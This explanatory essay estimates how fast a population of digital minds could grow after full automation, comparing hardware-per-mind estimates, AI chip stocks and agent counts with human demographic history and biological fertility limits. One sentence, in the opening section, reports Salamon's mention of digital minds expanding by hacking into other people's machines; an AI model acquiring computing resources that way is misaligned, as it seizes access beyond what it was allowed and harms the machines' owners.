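# How fast a population of digital minds could grow, compared with human population growth

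## What the claim says and how growth is measured

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. People have children one or two at a time and spend nearly twenty years raising them, but anyone who has a digital mind's program can copy it in minutes onto any suitable computer, and factories can build more computers. Some philosophers and economists have concluded that, once machines can do all the work of production, digital minds would multiply faster than the human population could.

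In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) briefly argue that digital populations could grow much faster than human ones. They raise the point while discussing what humans would owe to beings who can get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, since large numbers are one way that situation could arise. They note that software can reproduce exactly and quickly "provided computer hardware is available". The amount of hardware can increase quickly as long as its economic output pays for its manufacture, and the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen enormously over time. So even if people could at first afford only a few minds of a given ability, the number could soon grow exponentially or faster, "until limited by other constraints". Population changes that take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

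The argument rests on two processes that run at very different speeds, copying digital minds and building the hardware to run them. Salamon (2011) had already described the population expanding to fill the available hardware, with buyers adding copies until one more AI would earn less than its computation costs. She also mentions hacking into other people's machines as a route to expansion. Shulman and Bostrom give no growth rate or doubling time, so anyone who wants to test their argument has to supply the numbers.

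### What counts as a digital mind, and what "post-singularity" has to mean

Digital minds come in two kinds, emulations and artificial intelligences. An emulation, or em, starts from a particular human brain. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes scanning the brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also require the model to reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The technology is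 a long way from meeting this standard. In 2025, no method could record the individual spikes of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Unlike a brain simulation, an artificial intelligence is engineered and trained without being modeled on a particular brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, who judged brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of subjective experience in principle, but expected AI systems based on machine learning to have it first.

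Caviola and Saad build that capacity for experience into their definition of a digital mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead uses outward traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and does not require a system to have all of them. The two definitions may give very different head counts, but the choice between them matters less for growth. If only a tenth of all candidate systems are conscious, and that share stays constant, the conscious population is ten times smaller but grows at the same rate. Most of the estimate can therefore be made without settling which systems are conscious.

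"Post-singularity" needs a more careful definition, because writers use "singularity" for several different things. The claim requires full automation, meaning that machines can do every mental and physical task that production needs. Without it, the argument about copying digital minds still works, but building the hardware to run them would eventually be limited by the supply of human miners, electricians and chip engineers, whose numbers grow at the human rate.

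In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Holden Karnofsky lists what digital people would have to supply to increase the number of computers: raw materials, research and development, manufacturing, and energy. Each of these is a large industry, but the list is much shorter than "everything humans do". Karnofsky grants that minds without bodies might be poor substitutes for humans in some jobs, but thinks robots could in principle handle the mining and factory work.

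Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) make the same distinction for humanoid robots in *When will androids outnumber humans?*. Today's humanoids show what they call Direct growth, in which people organise the factories and existing robots contribute nothing to making new ones. In Replicative growth, existing robots help to produce new ones, so production rises with the population. Their model leaves out pure software, but computer chips, like humanoids, are made by human-run industry, and full automation would make them more like a breeding population. The claim is conditional on that change and does not predict when, or whether, it will happen.

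### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate r is the continuous proportional increase per year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by r. A population with r = 0.7 per year doubles about once a year, and one with r = 0.01 doubles in 69 years. A population that grows tenfold every year has r = 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), not 10 or 9.

Growth is exponential when the growth rate r stays constant. If a population of 1,000 digital minds doubles every year, it reaches about a million after ten years and a billion after twenty, and after twenty-three it exceeds the number of humans now alive. Most of the growth comes in the last few years, which is why an exponential process can look negligible for most of its history.

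In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate r rises with the population, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest version, r is proportional to the population N, which gives N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the date at which the formula gives an infinite population. The growth rate is then 1 divided by the number of years left until t*. The table compares two populations that start at one million and take 40 years to double for the first time.

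| Year | Exponential (millions) | Hyperbolic (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 70 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 80 | 4 | infinite |

A hyperbolic curve can fit centuries of data and still be useless as a forecast, because no real population becomes infinite and the curve must break down somewhere before t*. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to nearly 2,000 years of human population estimates and published the date at which it reached infinity, Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who says that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. But even if t* were still five and a half years away,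 the curve would require the human population to be growing at about 18 per cent a year, and the true figure is below 1 per cent. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the fit with data up to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, with t* now at 2030.

Shulman and Bostrom allow for growth faster than exponential, and Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* describes a feedback loop that could produce such hyperbolic growth: more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In his toy example, two people each have an idea that doubles the food supply, so two units of food become eight and feed eight people. Each of those eight has an idea that raises output by half, so eight units become about 205. The population grows by a factor of 4 in the first round and about 26 in the second. Among humans, the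 loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Cheap copying of minds would restore it, because extra output could be used directly to make more minds. How much growth would then accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, which Karnofsky notes could cancel the effect.

### Hardware divided by hardware per mind

One identity organises the whole estimate:

N = H/h

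The number of digital minds is N = H/h, where H is the hardware stock (all the computing equipment available to run them) and h is the hardware that one mind needs. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that the growth rate of N equals the growth rate of H plus the rate at which h falls. The number of minds can therefore grow only through more chips or through software that needs less hardware per mind.

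Measuring h requires a unit for counting digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, and they cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that the cost of a speed-up would at first rise roughly in proportion to the speed. A convenient unit is therefore the human-speed equivalent. A mind thinking at human pace counts as one, and a mind running ten times as fast, on about ten times the hardware, counts as ten. This unit also avoids the need to decide how many individuals are present, since the amount of thinking is the same whatever the answer. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might serve as a hundred people's virtual friend, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one.

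Shiller gives a worked example of the division. Suppose the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10^25 operations per second in 2050, 0.1 per cent of this capacity goes to digital minds, and each mind needs 10^18 operations per second. H is then 2 × 10^22 and N is 20,000. (Shiller mistakenly writes "two thousand", but the exponent printed next to it is correct.) By contrast, Shiller's optimistic projection for the same year is 284 billion. It uses the same 0.1 per cent share but assumes that each mind needs as much computation as a small language model.

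A gap that wide makes an estimate of the head count at a given date nearly useless, but it affects an estimate of growth much less. If the true h is a thousand times larger than assumed, the population reaches any given size about ten doublings late. At one doubling a year, that is a ten-year delay, and the growth rate is unchanged.

The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same identity to current trends. The computing capacity available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model of a given ability was growing about tenfold, so the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. As continuous rates, H grows at 0.92 a year and h falls at 2.30, which gives a combined growth rate of 3.22 and a doubling time of about eleven weeks.

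More than two thirds of that growth comes from software efficiency. This part is less dependable because Forethought's tenfold figure relies heavily on falling prices, which depend on competition as well as computation. Efficiency gains must also end eventually, because a mind of given ability presumably needs some minimum amount of computation. Once h stops falling, N can grow only as fast as H.

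The most common error in this subject is to mistake the speed of copying a file for the growth rate of a population. Suppose a copy takes one minute and every copy starts copying itself at once. One mind becomes a million in twenty minutes, and the copies outnumber humans in thirty-three. But if they have only the hardware in Shiller's example, which can run 20,000 minds, the doubling stops before the fifteenth minute. From then on, the population grows only as fast as people or machines add hardware and reduce h. The one-minute figure measures how fast minds can fill empty machines. Fast copying also lets an operator delete a mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, but that doesn't change how many are running.

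### Three meanings of "could not match"

The claim that human growth could not match digital growth has at least three readings:

- **A higher rate for a while.** Over some period, digital minds multiply faster than humans can.
- **A higher rate indefinitely.** They go on doing so without end.
- **A larger final population.** When growth is over, there are more of them than of us.

Shulman and Bostrom claim that the number of digital minds could grow explosively and come to vastly exceed the number of humans. This implies faster growth for a time and at least suggests a larger population. They do not claim that the faster growth would continue indefinitely, and their proviso about other constraints counts against that. Karnofsky says more bluntly that the economy might double every year or every month, but only until it ran short of atoms or energy.

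A high growth rate does not guarantee a large population. Zaccone and colleagues use a scenario in which the number of humanoid robots grows from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. This is an average r of 0.46, or a doubling every year and a half, yet humans would still outnumber robots by almost ten to one in 2050. Their model therefore has separate conditions for self-amplifying growth and parity with humans. Robot production becomes self-amplifying when existing robots produce new ones faster than old ones retire, while parity depends on how much growth has accumulated since then.

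A large lead in numbers does not guarantee a permanently higher growth rate. If digital minds levelled off at 100 billion and a human population of 10 billion kept growing at 0.5 per cent a year, humans would catch up after about 460 years, assuming nothing stopped them first.

The claim is about how fast the number of digital minds could grow, which may be faster than it is expected to grow. Shiller expects demand to limit their number before computing capacity does, because a person wants only so many virtual friends and assistants. The median forecast based on such uses is 1.3 billion digital minds in 2050, well below the human population. This does not contradict Shulman and Bostrom, who describe what hardware and economics would permit. A fair comparison therefore sets the fastest possible growth of digital minds against the fastest possible growth of humans, rather than the human growth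 that demographers expect.

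## How fast human populations grow, and the fastest they could

The world's population is growing by about 0.8 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in 87 years. Digital minds could exceed that rate without multiplying very quickly. But some human groups have doubled in less than twenty years, and the maximum growth rate biologically possible is higher still.

### The long record

Even 0.8 per cent is fast by historical standards. The population estimates in the table come from Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, for the years up to 1000, DeLong (1998) for 1500 to 1950, the US Census Bureau for 2000, and the United Nations for 2024. The growth rates and doubling times are calculated from these estimates.

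| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 3.3 to 4 | 0.001% | 58,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 16,000 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 to 170 | 0.07% | 980 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 140 |
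| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73% | 94 |
| 1950–2000 | 2,500 to 6,100 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 2000–2024 | 6,100 to 8,200 | 1.2% | 56 |

The first two rows are little better than guesses, since nobody can tell 3.3 million foragers from 4 million that long ago. The general pattern is more reliable. Bentley, Goldberg and Jasienska (1993), in *The Fertility of Agricultural and Non-Agricultural Traditional Societies*, put growth below 0.01 per cent a year for most of the time that humans lived by foraging, and at about 0.1 per cent after farming began. *Population Ecology*, a Stanford course text, reaches a similar figure by starting from a hypothetical first couple 200,000 years ago and finding that average growth of 0.011 per cent a year is enough to produce billions of people.

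Prehistoric populations grew much more slowly than human biology allows. Forager populations in recent times have often grown by more than 1 per cent a year. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* gives a rate of 1.38 per cent for the Hadza of Tanzania, even though their life expectancy at birth is only about 35 years. At that rate, a population of two would reach eight billion in about 1,600 years.

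The anthropologist Michael Gurven told UC Santa Barbara's news service that lower fertility alone could not plausibly account for the gap. Women in subsistence societies usually have at least five children, and they would have had to average three to explain it. He and Davison proposed that humans spread into new land while their numbers were growing and then suffered fairly frequent population crashes. If so, the average growth rate over many millennia includes both periods of growth and crashes, and it is a poor guide to how fast people can multiply.

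### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

From AD 1000 until the second half of the twentieth century, the doubling time gets shorter with each row of the table. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this acceleration with two assumptions. The first, from Malthus, is that technology limits population, because people multiply until income per person falls back to subsistence level. The second is that everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. A larger population contains more people who might have a useful idea, and all of them benefit from it, so technology improves faster.

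The mathematics is short. Let p be the population and A the level of technology. Total output is

Y = A × p^α

where α is less than 1, because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. If output per person always returns to a subsistence level s, then Y/p = s, and solving for p gives

p = (A/s)^(1/(1 − α))

Better technology supports more people, and the growth rate of p equals the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). Now suppose that each person contributes to technology at the rate g, so that A grows at the rate g × p. The population's growth rate is then

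r = g × p/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate rose roughly in line with population. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact, those that began with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The fit is loose in places. For example, the human population grew more slowly between AD 1 and 1000 than in the previous five millennia, although it was much larger. Robin Hanson interprets the past differently, fitting the history of world output with a series of exponentials, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

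DeLong notes that the population's growth rate stayed very roughly proportional to its size until 1950. In the century before then, the growth rate was about 0.43 percentage points for every billion people alive. At the same ratio, today's population would be growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, more than four times the actual rate.

Kremer's first assumption failed, but his second may well still be true, since more people presumably still have more ideas. For thousands of years, as Jones points out, better technology produced many more people but hardly raised their standard of living. Then consumption per person rose dramatically and families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer turned into extra people and the loop broke. The world's fertility rate fell from more than 5 children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population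 and other key findings* (2024). *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) shows that world population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in 1963 and had dropped below 1 per cent by 2020.

### Where the human population is heading

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. The peak is only a quarter above the 2024 population of 8.2 billion, which implies average growth of about 0.4 per cent a year until then. Large families account for little of this increase. Past growth has left the world with many young people, whose children will add to the population even if each couple has only enough to replace itself. The UN attributes 79 per cent of the increase up to 2054 to this momentum.

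The UN has lowered its projection in successive revisions. The 2019 edition projected that the population would still be growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 edition put the peak at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved the peak to 2084. The UN normally publishes a revision every two years, but it seems not to have published a newer one by late August 2026, when Our World in Data (2026) still pointed readers to the 2024 edition.

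The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak. Their model has the population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that global fertility may already have fallen to 2.2 births per woman or lower, and 2.2 is about the level at which a generation replaces itself. They find that fertility is falling in poor countries as well as rich ones, so rising income cannot be the whole explanation.

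Both projections depend mainly on how many children people will want. The best evidence on how many they could have comes from a few unusual populations.

### The fastest-growing human populations

The Hutterites are a communal Anabaptist church with farming colonies in Canada and the northern United States. They married young by modern standards, regarded birth control as murder, and had access to modern medicine. Demographers use their fertility, 10.9 births per woman, as a benchmark for fertility without deliberate birth control. Most societies without birth control have had far fewer births per woman. Bentley and colleagues found an average of 6.1 in 57 traditional populations.

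The Hutterites grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, according to Ingoldsby's *Hutterite Families*. He gives the increase as 4.12 per cent a year, apparently the fastest natural growth on record. Calculated from the two counts, the rate is slightly higher (r = 0.042), which doubles the population about every sixteen and a half years.

That pace did not last. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, births per woman fell from more than 10 in the mid-twentieth century to 4.8 by 1990, as Hutterites married later and more of them left. North America had 58,392 Hutterites in 2024. Between 2009 and 2024, the number of colonies grew by only about 0.8 per cent a year, no faster than the world's population.

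The Amish have kept up their growth for longer. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts 421,200 Amish in North America, with five or more children in the average family and at least 85 per cent of those children staying in the church. The college says the Amish double about every 20 years, although its figures for 2017 to 2026 imply 22. *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish* (Donnermeyer, 2015) estimates 20.5 years from household counts that local correspondents sent to an Amish magazine. Donnermeyer suspects that shrinking settlements are less likely to report, which would make the true doubling time somewhat longer. An r of 0.031 to 0.034 covers these estimates.

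Whole countries have occasionally come close to the Hutterite rate. In Venezuela in 1967, women had more than seven children each, and life expectancy was almost 70. If those birth and death rates had continued, the population would eventually have grown at a steady rate of r = 0.041, which *Population Ecology* takes as the realistic maximum for humans. Higher national figures usually involve migration, which can't add to the world's population. Donnermeyer notes that Qatar grew by 14 per cent a year between 2005 and 2010, almost entirely because foreign workers moved there.

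In principle, a group like the Amish could eventually raise the growth rate of the whole species. If several groups grow at different constant rates, the fastest one makes up a larger and larger share of the total, and the average growth rate rises towards that group's own. At r = 0.031, the Amish would pass 10 billion in about 325 years. The Hutterites are a reason to doubt that any group would keep its fertility so high for so long. Even if the Amish did, the world's population would grow at about 3 per cent a year, still below the Hutterite record.

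### The biological ceiling

The maximum growth rate depends mainly on two quantities. The net reproduction rate, R0, is the average number of daughters per woman who survive to the age of childbearing. The generation length, T, is roughly the average age of mothers when they give birth. The calculation counts only women because they limit the number of births. In each generation the population is multiplied by R0, so after T years it has grown by a factor of e^(rT) = R0. Taking logarithms gives

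r ≈ ln(R0)/T

About 48.8 per cent of babies are girls, so the 10.9 births in the Hutterite benchmark include 5.3 daughters. If 80 per cent of them survive to have children, R0 is about 4.3. With a generation of 31 years, r = ln(4.3)/31, or 0.047 a year. The survival rate and generation length are assumptions, but reasonable ones for a population that marries at 22 and goes on having children into the forties.

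This is a little higher than the observed 0.042. Much of the difference probably comes from the benchmark, since actual Hutterite families had just over ten children and about 5 per cent of women never married. With ten births per wife and 5 per cent of women unmarried, the formula also gives 0.042. The exact match is partly luck, because a generation two years longer or shorter would change r by about 0.003.

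In an extreme case, every woman has 15 children, all of them survive, and T is 27 years. Each woman would give birth about every 17 months from age 17 to 37. The American researchers who documented Hutterite fertility in the 1950s put the human maximum at 12 to 14 children, so an average of 15 is probably beyond what any real population could achieve. Under these assumptions, R0 is 7.3 and r = ln(7.3)/27, or 0.074, so the population doubles every nine and a half years.

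*Population Ecology* gives a growth rate almost as high for ordinary Hutterite fertility, at 6.9 per cent a year with no deaths and 5.2 per cent with low mortality. Both figures are too high, because the calculation appears to count sons as daughters. Its formula covers only women, so entering 0.3 births a year over about thirty years gives each woman nine daughters, or roughly nineteen children. Halving the birth rate lowers the no-deaths figure to about 4.6 per cent, close to the Hutterites' actual growth rate.

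About 7 per cent a year is a generous ceiling for human population growth. It's nearly nine times the current rate, and no population has come near it.

### What could raise the ceiling

Having more children raises r only a little, because the formula uses the logarithm of R0. Going from 15 births per woman to 30, with T unchanged, would raise r from 0.074 to 0.099. In practice, a woman would need more fertile years to have that many children, and births late in life add even less to r. If medicine allowed women to keep having a child every 17 months until age 57, r would rise by less than one percentage point. Longer lives would have almost no effect on long-run growth unless people also had more children.

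Shorter generations matter more. Halving the generation time, T, doubles the growth rate, r, but T can't fall below the age of puberty as long as people reproduce in the ordinary way. With T at 27 years, each woman would need to have about 134 million surviving daughters for the population to double every year.

Technology could remove some of these limits. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* puts the chance of conception at 20 to 30 per cent per menstrual cycle, and describes how breastfeeding spaced births in earlier societies. Fertility treatment and bottle-feeding already partly overcome these two limits. Artificial wombs, if anyone could build them, would remove the need for pregnancy. Men could then have as many children as women, and the number of births would depend on how many children people were willing to raise.

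Raising children would still take about twenty years. If every adult, male or female, raised ten children to replace them, with a new generation every 20 years, the growth rate r would be ln(10)/20, or 0.115 per year, and the population would double every six years. With a hundred children per adult, which would surely require machines to do most of the work, it would double every three years. Doubling every year would require about 1.05 million children per adult.

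But full automation could undermine this calculation too. If machines ran the artificial wombs and raised the children, births would no longer depend on the number of human adults. They would depend on how quickly factories could build wombs, nurseries, houses and farms, so the human population could in principle grow as fast as industry does. The 7 per cent ceiling would not apply, because it assumes that people bear their own children.

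Such a civilisation would still have to wait for its children to grow up, whereas a copy of an adult digital mind can start work at once. If the human population doubled every year in this way, half of all people would be under a year old, and only about one in a million would be over twenty.

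## How many digital minds a given amount of hardware can run

The size of a digital population depends on H, the hardware stock, and h, the hardware one mind needs. Outsiders can estimate H to within a factor of about two. Estimates of h run from a few trillion operations per second to 10^25, a range of more than a trillionfold. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Some are for the computation needed to do everything a brain does, some are for the computation needed to simulate one particular brain, and others are based on how much computation today's AI systems use to do an hour of a person's work.

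### Matching the brain

The usual source for estimates of the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its main calculation is based on the number of signals passed between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, reproducing all of them takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

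Carlsmith compares this with other approaches, such as scaling up from the computation needed to replace the retina, and concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21, a bound based on the brain's small energy supply.

This method doesn't depend on how today's AI works, and we know a mind can run on the amount of computation the brain uses, whatever that is, because the brain does. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes we have the right software, which might be very hard to write. The estimate could also be too high, since evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think.

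An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 operations per second, the same as the central figure, so at that figure one H100 runs one human-speed mind. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which adds up sales by the main chip designers. That would be enough to run more than 15 million minds.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that it grew by an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 2.6-fold growth for a recent year. At those rates, 15 million would grow to between 36 and 45 million by early December 2026.

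Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing. These figures give another estimate of the world total, 44 million H100-equivalents as early as July. That is probably too high for July, because the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction. Rounding down to 40 million for now gives 40 million minds at Carlsmith's central figure.

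Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these per second, twice the 10^15 figure for more precise 16-bit operations. But chips running language models usually achieve only a fraction of their rated speed, and the count includes some chips that have been delivered but are still waiting for a data centre.

### Simulating a particular brain

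Carlsmith's figure is for the computation needed to do a brain's work by any method. An emulation has to reproduce a particular person's brain, and simulating a machine's parts usually takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes vastly more computation than adding the numbers directly.

How much more depends on which biological details matter. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail and estimated what most of them would need to run in real time:

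- At level 4, the computer simulates individual neurons as simple units that fire and pass signals on. This takes about 10^18 operations per second.
- Level 5 divides each neuron into many compartments and follows the electrical activity in each, for about 10^22.
- Level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in those compartments and costs about 10^25.

Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap expected one of these three levels to be detailed enough. If an emulation instead had to track individual molecules, the figure would be about 10^43, and no plausible amount of hardware could run even one emulation.

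The world's present stock of 40 million H100-equivalents could run 40,000 emulations at level 4 or four at level 5. A single emulation at level 6 would need 250 times that stock.

Even the 40,000 is probably too high, because it ignores memory. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 needs about 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, or 8,000 terabytes per brain. Based on hardware figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips can do about 10^18 low-precision operations per second and has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. That is roughly enough operations for one such emulation, but storing one brain would take almost 390 racks. By the same figures, all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could supply the operations for about 42,000 emulations, but their fast memory would hold only about 100.

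Engineers could design machines with more memory per unit of computation, and presumably would if emulation worked. They could also use slower, cheaper storage, but the emulation would then spend much of its time waiting for data. Today's stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to how many emulations could run.

### Comparing a model's output with a worker's

Neither approach uses evidence from AI systems that already do human work. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It compared the output of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, with a person's output, measuring both in tokens (pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word).

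OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 480,000 of them to run models for users. At realistic efficiency, these could do about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message volume provides a check. It was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for businesses using the model directly, makes 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

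People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token does as much as a token of human thought. It seems to do less on software tasks. On tasks that the testing group METR had timed with human programmers, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work. At that rate, OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

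Epoch AI blended the two approaches and arrived at 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

For comparison, it also divided the same 10^25 daily operations by Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 per second and got about 100,000 workers. It describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. A factor of three comes from working hours, because the brain figure is for a mind that runs all day and the token figure is for an eight-hour shift. The rest arises because GPT-5 uses less computation than a brain is estimated to use. At the METR exchange rate, keeping up with a programmer takes between 28 and 280 tokens per second, or roughly 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second. Carlsmith's central figure is between 6 and 360 times higher.

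A complete digital mind may need more than 10^13 operations per second. GPT-5 could match a programmer on certain tasks but failed at others however long it ran. The small amount of computation it used on the first group is weak evidence of how much the second would need. Epoch AI says its 7 million could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees.

The same article describes AI as "potentially impacting the jobs of tens of millions of workers", meaning human workers, whereas the 7 million are digital. A job is affected even if AI takes over only part of it, so 7 million digital workers could plausibly change several times as many human jobs. Employers would have a strong reason to use AI wherever it could do the task, since debugging that takes a programmer an hour and costs $50 to $100 might cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

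The estimate of seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents works out to about 15 per chip. At that rate, the world's 40 million chips would support almost 600 million eight-hour workers, or about 200 million minds running day and night, if the chips did nothing else. With OpenAI's actual efficiency, the brain method would give only about 10 million.

The cluster that trains a model can also run it afterwards, so one can estimate how many copies its owner could run at once from the size of the training run, without counting chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. A cluster that trained a model on D tokens can therefore produce about 3D tokens in the same time, whatever the size of the model.

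In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the cluster that trained it. With about 10 trillion training tokens and 115 days of training, the cluster could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text. Training would need 100 times as much computation, but the number of copies would increase only tenfold, because each would need ten times as much computation to run.

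Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected better algorithms to keep the cost per token roughly flat as models improved, so that nearly all the new hardware could run new copies. He therefore estimated that there could be perhaps 100 million human-equivalents by the time AI reached human level.

### Counting what fits in memory

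Each time a language model produces a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored intermediate results from the conversation so far. For many uses this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so dividing the hardware's total operations by the operations needed per token can overstate how many minds it can run.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and reading them once takes just under a millisecond. A thousand-token answer needs a thousand readings, but all the users on the rack can share them. In the idealised version of the calculation, one user's request takes 0.87 seconds and 869 users' requests together take 1.3 seconds, so running 868 more instances adds only about 0.4 seconds.

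When each instance keeps 8,000 tokens of text in context, the hardware can serve 869 users before extra users slow everyone down. That limit falls to 130 users when each instance keeps 25,000 tokens.

A digital mind that remembers what it has been doing needs a lot of text in view, and chips produce fewer tokens per second when requests are long. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with short requests, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens. If one model token matches one token of human thought, the first figure is equivalent to 2.4 billion minds running at human speed. If keeping up with a person takes 280 tokens per second, the second is equivalent to fewer than 2 million. These two results differ more than a thousandfold for the same chips and model.

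In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) base their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, because it limits how many AI chips companies can make. They take projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips it could equip, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model such as those behind the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex.

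Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a figure of 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

The number of agents per chip therefore matters as much as the number of chips. NVIDIA reports 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 on a coding benchmark, and 1.4 on its older H200. If the GB300 rate applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s, and the range for frontier models would be only one to five agents per chip. NVIDIA sells both chips and has an incentive to advertise the difference. Still, the fortyfold improvement in agents per chip is far larger than the increase in operations per second, which is about 2.5-fold.

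Li and Bye estimate how many agents the hardware could run if all of it were used for that, although companies also need chips to train models and do research. They note that slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware's use. For their revenue estimate, they assume that only 20 per cent of the computing serves paying customers. If only that share ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million frontier agents. They also doubt whether there will be enough work for so many.

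### Instances, workers and minds

A running session, a worker and a mind are different things, but the estimates switch between them easily. Li and Bye convert their 33 to 171 million agents into 140 to 700 million full-time employees, without adding any hardware or minds, because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40.

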